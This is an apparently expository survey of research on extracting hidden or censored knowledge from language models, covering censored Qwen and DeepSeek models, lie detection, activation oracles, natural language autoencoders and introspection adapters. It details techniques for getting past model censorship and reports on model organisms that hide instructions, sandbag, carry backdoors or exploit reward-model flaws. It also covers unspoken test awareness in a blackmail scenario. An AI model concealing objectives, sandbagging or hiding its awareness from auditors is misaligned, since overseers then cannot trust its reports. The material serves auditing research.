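The main experiments use Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Both fit on a single graphics processor, which makes white-box methods practical. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Tibet, Taiwan, COVID, the Great Leap Forward and Xi Jinping. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers, giving 0 for false claims, 50 for a refusal and 100 for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, limiting how many came from each topic. They tuned the methods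 on 10 of these questions and tested them on the other 90.

A question the model always refused would average 50, so the list favours questions that produce false claims, and the results should be read with that in mind. Casademunt and colleagues preferred these questions because they expected that removing the model's ability to refuse would by itself end most of the censorship on questions it always refuses.

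To find out what a truthful answer should contain, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model of roughly similar ability, each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims, another model helped merge duplicates, and Gemini 3 Flash checked each remaining claim. The researchers kept only claims that passed this check and appeared in at least three of the 20 answers, which left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about why the dissident Liu Xiaobo was detained in 2008, the facts include that he helped draft Charter 08 and that this manifesto called for democratic freedoms.

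The censored models then answered each test question ten times under each method. Gemini 3 Flash scored each answer's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness, and recorded whether the answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. A second measure pooled the ten answers and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it. For example, if three answers mention Charter 08, one denies that it was connected to the arrest and six omit it, the fact counts as recovered.

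### Getting the facts out

The three methods that Casademunt and colleagues single out are simple to describe.

- **Sampling without the chat format.** The prompt is an ordinary document that introduces a conversation with a censored Chinese AI. It gives the question and an evasive answer, then comments that a more objective AI would have said something else. The document breaks off just after the label "Unbiased AI:", and the model continues it.
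- **Few-shot prompting.** Before the test question, the model sees 16 questions from TruthfulQA with truthful answers that it wrote earlier.
- **Honesty fine-tuning.** The version that did best on the ten tuning questions uses conversations generated by Qwen3-32B. The user asks whether the previous reply was fully honest and unbiased, and the assistant assesses it. Some of the earlier replies really were honest, so the right assessment isn't always a confession.

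The table gives the average honesty score for each method, and the percentage of answers that contradict at least one fact.

| Method | 32B: honesty score | 32B: answers with a false claim | 8B: honesty score | 8B: answers with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Started answer | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
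| Speaking as the user | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% |
| No chat format | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Few-shot prompting | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for reference | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

No method is best on both models. Few-shot prompting has the best honesty score on the 32B model, but on the 8B model it raises the score only modestly and slightly increases the number of answers with false claims. Honesty fine-tuning is best on the 8B model, but on the 32B model it does about as well as a short instruction to be honest. Steering, one of the more elaborate methods, scores higher than fine-tuning on the 32B model, so the ranking from Anthropic's suite doesn't fully carry over.

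Having the model speak as the user nearly solved two of the three secret-keeping games, but here it made the honesty score worse. The 8B model usually ended the user's message after a few words, which also explains why its answers contained so few false claims. The 32B model tended to finish the user's message and then reply as the assistant, still censored.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested the models after removing the direction in their activations that produces refusals. On the 8B model, this cut refusals from 17.6% of answers to 0.6%, but answers with false claims rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. A model that can't refuse may repeat the official account instead. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference to their honesty.

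Pooling ten answers gives a better idea of what the models know. On the 32B model, ordinary questions recovered 69% of the facts, and the best methods recovered about 86%. On the 8B model, honesty fine-tuning raised the figure from 26% to 73%. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must have learned the facts earlier. The fine-tuning conversations came from Qwen, so the model didn't pick up the facts from a Western model's writing either.

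That is good evidence that the model has stored the information, but less clear evidence that it believes it. The prompt without the chat format asks what an unbiased AI would say, and a model could answer well by knowing what foreign sources report, whether or not it treats those reports as true. The continuations also often include false statements attributed to the censored AI, so the model can evidently write both accounts and track which speaker gives each one.

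### Three larger models

Casademunt and colleagues applied the two best black-box methods to three much larger censored models. The table shows the percentage of facts recovered from ten answers.

| Model | Ordinary question | No chat format | Few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

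Greater size evidently didn't make the censorship harder to bypass. Without the chat format, DeepSeek-R1's honesty score rose from 15.3 to 82.6, closer to the uncensored reference than either small Qwen model came. In the few-shot version, its written reasoning often mentioned that the user had been asking various factual questions, which seemed to make it more likely to answer the sensitive one.

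The paper describes the two methods as performing very similarly on these models. That is fair for DeepSeek-R1, but on Qwen3.5 the honesty score was 75.6 without the chat format and 50.5 with few-shot prompting.

None of the methods eliminated false claims. Without the chat format, 5.6% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 13.8% of Qwen3.5's still contradicted a fact, and with few-shot prompting, 31.0% of Qwen3.5's answers did. GPT-4.1 mini's rate was 3.9% when measured against facts taken from its own answers, which gives some idea of how much of these rates is scoring noise. An auditor who didn't already know the history could not easily pick out the false claims in an otherwise frank answer.

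### Asking a model to judge its own answer

One possible way to detect a model's dishonest answers is to have the same model check them. Casademunt and colleagues did this with two prompts. The first presents the answer as another model's work and asks whether it is accurate, unbiased and not evasive. The second is a follow-up from the user, asking whether the model's last response contained anything false or biased.

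They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of untruthful answers the judge flags and the percentage of truthful answers it doesn't flag. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | 32B's answers | 8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Same model, answer presented as another's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Same model, asked about its last response | 75.3% | 34.4% |
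| Honesty-tuned model, answer presented as another's | 79.8% | 85.8% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The 32B model comes close to the uncensored judge, even though it wrote the false answers itself. The 8B model is further behind because it wrongly flags 29% of truthful answers, though this figure is uncertain because there were few truthful answers from that model to test. The comparison also has two built-in advantages: GPT-4.1 mini supplied the facts that determine which answers count as truthful, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers, which makes the task easier for every judge.

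When asked directly about its last response, the 8B model admitted a fault in 52% of its truthful answers but only 21% of its untruthful ones. It recognised most of those untruthful answers when they were presented as someone else's. Because the two questions differ so little, this suggests that the difficulty lies in admitting the falsehood rather than recognising it.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found the same pattern across 12 settings and eight families of open models. They identified lies much as the MASK benchmark does, by comparing answers given under pressure with answers to neutral questions. Asking whether "the assistant" had lied worked better than asking "did you lie?" at every model size. The prompts differed in other ways too. The shortest self-report prompt allowed only a one-letter answer, while the third-person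 prompt asked for a rationale and a score.

Larger models scored much higher. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with simple prompts, Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, and smaller models were close to chance. The highest scores may partly reflect clues in the transcript, since a prompt telling the model to protect a client's reputation is a strong hint that the reply may be false.

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, barely above prompting alone. A detector trained on a model pretending it couldn't draw ASCII art worked well on a model deliberately playing chess badly, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The detectors seem to have learned what particular situations look like.

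Hopkins and colleagues suggest another explanation for some of the failures, that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, examples in the prompt mark each correct option with a star. The model then picks a starred option that is wrong and gives a plausible justification that never mentions the star. If whatever produces the justification has no information about the star's influence, asking the model whether it lied can't reveal that influence. The labels were also uncertain, and about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

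The probe's results on the censored models also need some caution. Casademunt and colleagues trained it on pairs of identical true statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, where only the user's request for accurate or false information differed. The training data therefore contained no false statements, and the probe may have learned to detect the instruction. The researchers also set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat, yet it flagged 43% of the 32B model's truthful answers on censored topics. The threshold evidently doesn't carry over from everyday conversation to sensitive subjects.

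### Revealing a secret or erasing it

Some of the simple methods may work by interfering with concealment, whether or not they encourage honesty. On the 32B model, filling the prompt with random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness noticeably raised the honesty score. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that censorship training may weaken in conversations with several turns. Using more than 16 truthful examples made few-shot prompting less effective.

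Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of chat instructions and answers, also made the censored models more truthful, though less so than the honesty data. This can't be explained entirely by further training damaging the censorship, because training on Alpaca answers rewritten by DeepSeek-V3.2 brought no improvement. The original answers may have moved the models towards the views of a less censored assistant. Or the rewritten answers may have been closer to what Qwen would have written anyway, so training on them changed the weights less.

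Fine-tuning can destroy a secret instead of revealing it, which matters even more when the secret was planted. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) rebuilt the encoded-instruction model and fine-tuned it on Anthropic's honesty data. Before this training, the model followed its hidden instruction on about 82% of the prompts that contained one and admitted it on less than 1%. Afterwards, it confessed on 89.8% of those prompts but followed the instruction on only 12.5%, so most of its confessions were to something it hadn't done.

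It also confessed on 52% of prompts that had no hidden instruction. Confessions were only about 1.7 times as likely when the prompt had a hidden instruction ($0.898/0.518$), so they are of little use to an auditor. Training on just 500 examples of ordinary Alpaca chat reduced instruction-following to about 8%, so erasing the behaviour didn't require honesty data.

Their figures do contain one result in favour of honesty training. The model still followed the instruction on 22 of the 176 prompts that contained one, and it confessed on 21 of those 22 (11.9% of the 176). However, by then it was confessing nearly all the time.

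Wang and colleagues didn't report how often their models still followed the encoded instructions after honesty training. Some of the rise from 27% to 52% could therefore come from models that no longer followed those instructions and so had nothing to hide. This objection doesn't apply to the 0.82 from self-classification, because that method doesn't change the weights.

The concern that training might simply erase the planted behaviour also has less force for censored models. If training erases the encoded-instruction model's planted behaviour, there is nothing left to reveal. But censorship hides facts that the model learned separately, so training that erases the censorship can leave those facts intact and easier to elicit. That is a success for someone who wants the facts, even if it doesn't show that the model has become more honest in general.

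The elaborate methods may also work better than these comparisons suggest. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports a refined form of steering that raised honesty on the MASK benchmark from 53.6% to 81.2% while largely avoiding the loss of ability that steering often causes. The steering direction came from the model before it became misaligned. A developer might have that earlier version, but an outside auditor often wouldn't.

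A more serious limitation is that nobody is known to have trained the censored models to resist these methods. Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that the censorship may be weak. In the study by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, the hardest models to audit were ones trained not to confess. A developer could also train a model to hide a secret in long conversations and in text without the chat format. The results on censored models don't show how well the simple methods would work after such training.

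## Training a second model to put activations into words

Most of the simple honesty methods need the tested model to tell the truth. Another approach leaves that model unchanged and trains a second one to read its activations. A probe also reads activations, but it answers only the question its training labels covered. The logit lens returns a list of words that someone still has to interpret. A language model that accepts activations as input could answer any question about them in ordinary sentences, as the SmartVault's reporter was meant to.

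In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) named this task and trained a model to do it. The main obstacle was that activations come without descriptions to train on, so they controlled what the activations should contain. They put an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, in front of an ordinary exchange, and had another language model write questions and answers about the instruction. A copy of the original model, the decoder, then received activations from the exchange and learned to give those answers. When the decoder doesn't receive activations from the instruction itself, it has to rely on whatever trace the instruction left in the activations from later text.

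The decoder learns from information that researchers put into a prompt, not from information a model was concealing, so using it this way assumes that its skill will carry over to hidden knowledge.

### How an activation oracle works

*Activation Oracles* tested that assumption in December 2025. An activation oracle is a decoder trained on more varied data, in the hope that it can answer questions unlike those in its training. It starts as a copy of the model it will read, and works as follows:

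1. Run the tested model on a prompt and record its activations $v_1,\dots,v_K$ at one layer.
2. Give the oracle the layer's number, $K$ placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activations $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h_i'=h_i+\|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

4. Let the oracle write its answer.

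Here $\|h\|$ is the length of the list $h$ treated as an arrow. If $h_i=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and $v_i=(0,20)$, the formula adds $5\times(0,1)$ and gives $(3,9)$. Doubling $v_i$ would not change the result, so the oracle gets the activation's direction at a size it can handle. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's activations instead of adding to them, but when the team that built the oracles tried this, the activations grew too large.

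The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a hidden instruction, taken from Pan and colleagues' data;
- yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets, such as "Is this statement true?";
- context prediction, where the oracle receives up to 20 neighbouring activations and has to produce the tokens that came before or after them.

Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply more of it. Adding each kind of data generally improved the results.

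### Tests far from the training data

The oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models, but the main tests used fine-tuned models, including the ones trained to keep secrets. The oracle found the secret word more often than earlier interpretability methods did. On the encoded instruction, it scored 59, compared with 52 for the best earlier white-box method, but simply letting the model speak as the user had already scored 97. The oracle is easier to use than the earlier tools, which needed a separate procedure for each secret. Still, the researchers wrote two questions per secret and used validation prompts to choose the better one, which an auditor who didn't know the secret couldn't do.

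Another test used models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations and was asked to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent that read the oracle's answers averaged about 2 out of 5, the score for recognising the subject of the fine-tuning but not that anything was wrong with the model. Minder and colleagues' method of reading activation differences did equally well, but tuning it took about 100 trial runs. Higher scores may not have been possible, since most of these models behaved normally on other subjects.

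In the hardest test, researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people. They then gave each model only the sentence "My name is" with a person's name, and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The facts weren't in the prompt, so the oracle was getting at least some of them from the activations. However, the oracle answers even when it has no good basis for an answer, because its training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty.

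### Reading the model's state or reconstructing the text

An oracle's correct answer may be weak evidence about the tested model's internal state. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, call the main problem text inversion, in which the oracle works out what the nearby text says and then answers from that text, as any other language model could. About 600,000 of the oracle's million training examples train it to recover nearby words.

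To separate the two, Jakkli and colleagues looked for identical words produced in different states. They gave Qwen3-32B either a complete problem, such as one giving the length and width of a swimming pool, or a version with only the floor area. They took 54 neutral fragments that could appear in either case, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same classification in both cases for 53 of the 54 fragments. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete. This is strong evidence against the oracle if the activations at those words encode the difference, which a probe could have checked.

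In another experiment, the model was verifying that $17\times23=391$ and was about to reconsider. When researchers replaced the algebraic identity in its earlier reasoning with a check of the last digit, the oracle's answer changed correctly. But the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the activations the oracle was reading, and every correct update in that experiment repeated a nearby keyword.

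Questions about censored topics pose a further problem because the oracle is a copy of the model it reads, so it already has the censored facts in its own weights. Qwen's oracle sometimes revealed more about Tiananmen and Falun Gong without activations than with them, apparently because its training had weakened its censorship.

One result suggests that the oracle does more than text inversion. Jakkli and colleagues steered a model towards the concept of a pirate. The steering was so slight that a language model reading the output did not detect it, but the oracle did.

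Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made four changes in response:

- They replaced Pan and colleagues' questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the tested model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first, but possible from its activations.
- They used activations from five neighbouring layers, starting a little past the middle of the model.
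- They took the context-prediction text from the model's own writing instead of web pages.
- They doubled the strength with which activations enter the oracle.

On Bauer and colleagues' new benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Answers became more specific and at first contained more invented details, but the score for avoiding these then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% as the other changes were added. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial. Their way of writing questions makes text inversion less rewarding during training, but the oracle can still do it.

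They also found that some of the poor results came from how researchers scored the answers. Qwen's oracles tend to say "no" to everything, so on one test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" distinguished cases where the right answer was "yes" from those where it was "no", with an AUROC of 0.83.

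Repeated sampling helps filter out invented answers. A single attempt at the secret word was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten samples for each question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. This left answers to only 19.4% of the questions, but 94.3% of those answers were right. An auditor can use this filter without knowing the secret, though it wouldn't remove a mistake the oracle makes consistently.

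### Turning an activation into text and back

An oracle needs someone to choose the question and, during training, someone to supply answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires neither. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model being tested. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor predicts the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

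Training starts with guesses written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. Without this first stage, the verbalizer's text became garbled in some early runs, even while reconstruction improved.

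The second stage is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. The verbalizer writes several explanations $z$ of each activation $h$, and each earns

$$r(h,z)=-\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2,$$

where $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same explanations, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its original style.

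Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\text{average of }\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose there are just two activations, $(1,0)$ from a text about cats and $(0,1)$ from a text about dogs. Their average is $(0.5,0.5)$, and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions are $(0.96,0.28)$ and $(0.28,0.96)$, each has a squared error of $0.04^2+0.28^2=0.08$, so the FVE is $1-0.08/0.5=0.84$. Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect reconstruction 1. The Claude NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

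### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, a hypothesis they could check without the NLA. They later found training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

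In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this. The explanations mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

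The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects the model's behavior. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model along the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when steered along a random direction. This is good evidence that the reconstructor connects words with what they mean to the model. It is weaker evidence about the verbalizer, since a person could have written the same sentence.

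### Unspoken awareness of being tested

One of the audit's tests gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test, but an explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. More than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

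These percentages depend on the counting rule. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, a response with 50 explanations would have about a 5% chance of counting as aware ($1-0.999^{50}\approx0.049$). The real conversations provide a baseline for such errors, but the researchers present the measure only as a way to compare conditions, not as the probability that the model believes it is in a test. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than the model's own statements did, because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant part of a long response.

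Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect that belief. Measured awareness was higher on evaluations than in real use, tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, and rose or fell as they steered the model towards or away from awareness. The first two comparisons are weaker evidence because the text changes too, so a verbalizer that only recognised test-like text would produce the same results. Steering is better evidence because it changes the activations while the prompt stays the same. But the steering direction came from prompts stating that the model was being tested, so the result shows that the verbalizer can detect the concept of being tested, not that the model believes it is being tested.

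### Finding the hidden objective

The automated auditing benchmark is based on Anthropic's game from March 2025, in which a model secretly exploits flaws in reward models. An AI auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. These rates aren't comparable with the 13% success rate of earlier AI auditors, which used a different model and set-up.

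The NLA's training text contained nothing about reward-model flaws, but its two halves began as copies of the tested model, which had learned about those flaws from documents. The explanations therefore elicited knowledge already in the weights, although it is unclear how much came from the activation and how much from the verbalizer's memory. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea linking them.

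The result depended on the layer. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model produced text about the individual biases but never about reward models. An auditor who didn't know the secret would not have had the earlier finding to guide the choice of layer. When the auditor could search only the pretraining documents, the NLA didn't help, because searching for "reward model" found the answer almost immediately. When the auditor had access to all the training data, it mostly searched the later stages, and the NLA raised its success rate.

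### Invented details

NLA explanations often describe things that aren't in the text. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than specific details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible given the text, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details.

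The rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs' explanations stayed roughly flat throughout training. One might expect it to fall, since false claims should make reconstruction harder, and deleting a true claim from an explanation does hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

Zhang and Turner tested how accurate the descriptions used to train an NLA need to be. In the first stage of training, they gave an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false.

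| Initial descriptions | FVE after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Part of the reason may be that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph, which describes that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Reinforcement learning did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. When Claude ended every description with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

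*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in their explanations. In one case, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The explanations still contain a good deal of information, because another model could use them to pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The 76–93% can also include true claims, since a correct statement about the model's unspoken thoughts would count as unsupported.

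When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. They proposed instead rewarding explanations that help a network remove noise from a corrupted activation. This limited the increase but did not eliminate the problem.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed one specific claim at a time in explanations from the Qwen NLA. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. That is a lower bound on the share of claims that reflect the activation, because the test often misses information that the activation is known to contain. Reconstruction held up when the explanations were paraphrased but got much worse when the main content words were hidden, so the score seems to depend on the general subject.

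### Why reconstruction can't certify an explanation

In the cat-and-dog example, suppose the verbalizer describes the first activation as about dogs and the second as about cats. If the reconstructor turns "dogs" into $(0.96,0.28)$ and "cats" into $(0.28,0.96)$, the FVE is still 0.84 even though both explanations are false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that any consistent relabelling of the explanations leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, provided that the reconstructor undoes it.

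As with the theorems about CCS, training may never find such a solution. Starting from ordinary summaries makes a complete swap of meanings unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French barely affected reconstruction. This is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but it doesn't rule out false statements whose meaning survives translation. In Dingeto's small artificial worlds, where the true content of each activation was known, all five standard runs developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on, though a separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use it.

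Denamganaï also tested the Qwen and Gemma NLAs on real conversations. A judge model read an explanation and had to rank a true account of the conversation above fluent alternatives with one or two altered claims. On a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. An activation oracle's answers did little better than the explanations, at 19%. When given the conversation itself, the judge scored 92–100%. The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

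Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same distinction philosophically in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. They compare this to people who sincerely explain their actions with reasons that had nothing to do with the actual causes.

The fault resembles the human simulator's, since both can give an account that fits the visible evidence without reporting what the model has worked out. The verbalizer is even trained at first to imitate Claude's guesses from the visible text. But an NLA's unreliability is easier to discover, because it makes mistakes that anyone with the text can see, while the human simulator is right wherever people can check. Claims about hidden motives remain just as hard to verify, and those are the claims for which an auditor would want an NLA.

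### Tests of what the explanations add

A fairer test of elicitation is whether explanations contain something the model can't report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. This is good evidence that NLAs can bring out information that ordinary questions don't, even if many individual claims in the explanations are false. The advantage may shrink with more capable models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

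Every score improved sharply during the first 100 training steps. By step 500, the scores for identifying a book's period and for describing unspoken mathematical reasoning had fallen, even though reconstruction kept improving. For six secret words, the NLA named the word more often when given an activation from an earlier layer than the one it had trained on.

Bazzani and Mossing improved most of their scores by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. They also rewarded claims that a judge model could confirm from the text and penalized false ones. Applying this reward throughout training made the verbalizer vague and hedged, so they used it only for the last 50 steps. A reward like this can improve only claims that someone can check, and honesty about the text might not carry over to claims about the model's reasoning.

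An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so using one on every token of a long transcript is impractical. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations and explaining the average. Averaging made it easier to detect a passage where the model had invented a record after a tool failed, because the signal was present throughout the passage. But it made the secret word harder to find, because that signal was strongest at a single point.

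None of their changes had much effect on one score. To measure it, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option, and checked whether the explanation revealed that the mark had caused the mistake. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the mark. Denamganaï's results on two other models suggest a different reason. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, so at least in those models the verbalizer left out information that was present.

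## Training a model to report on itself

An outside reader can miss information that a model's activations contain, as the NLAs did when their explanations left out the hint that had led to an answer. The tested model might describe itself better, because its later layers already use information that an outside reader has to learn to decode. A model commenting on an answer it has just written can also draw on the activations it computed while writing, through attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

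Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, cite earlier experiments that support this idea. Models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it, and models needed much less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model. *Introspective Interpretability* adds that training a model to act in line with its own short explanations could make it more predictable.

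There may be a limit to what a model can be trained to report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that a model can put only a small set of its internal representations into words, while a much larger amount of processing happens automatically.

### What would count as introspection

Atkinson and colleagues count a self-report as introspection only if it is faithful, meaning it matches what the model does, and grounded, meaning the process it describes causes the report. If a model says it prefers cheap hotels based only on what most people prefer, its report may be faithful, but it isn't grounded.

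Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, instead require the process behind the report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, likewise argue that a test of introspection shouldn't be solvable from the input text. They add that the model must represent its own state as well as be in it. A model that finds a mistake by rereading its answer meets none of these standards, because another model could have found the same mistake.

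### Introspection adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model or remove. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained one that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning taught it:

1. Make many copies of a model $M$, and give each copy its own adapter $\Delta_i$, trained to produce one known behaviour.
2. Write a first-person description of each behaviour, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm".
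3. Train one shared adapter $A$, attached to each copy in turn, to make that copy give its own description when someone asks about its unusual characteristics. The weights of $M$ and $\Delta_i$ stay fixed.
4. Attach $A$ to a copy whose behaviour is unknown, and ask the same kind of question.

For a question $x$ and a correct description $y$, the third step minimises the average of

$$-\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y\mid x).$$

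Since $A$ is the same for every copy, it can do well only by making the answer depend on what $\Delta_i$ changed, rather than by storing one answer.

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, and the training behaviours came from eight families:

| Family | Copies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
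| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Obscured harm | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, among harmless quirks |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Simple rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |

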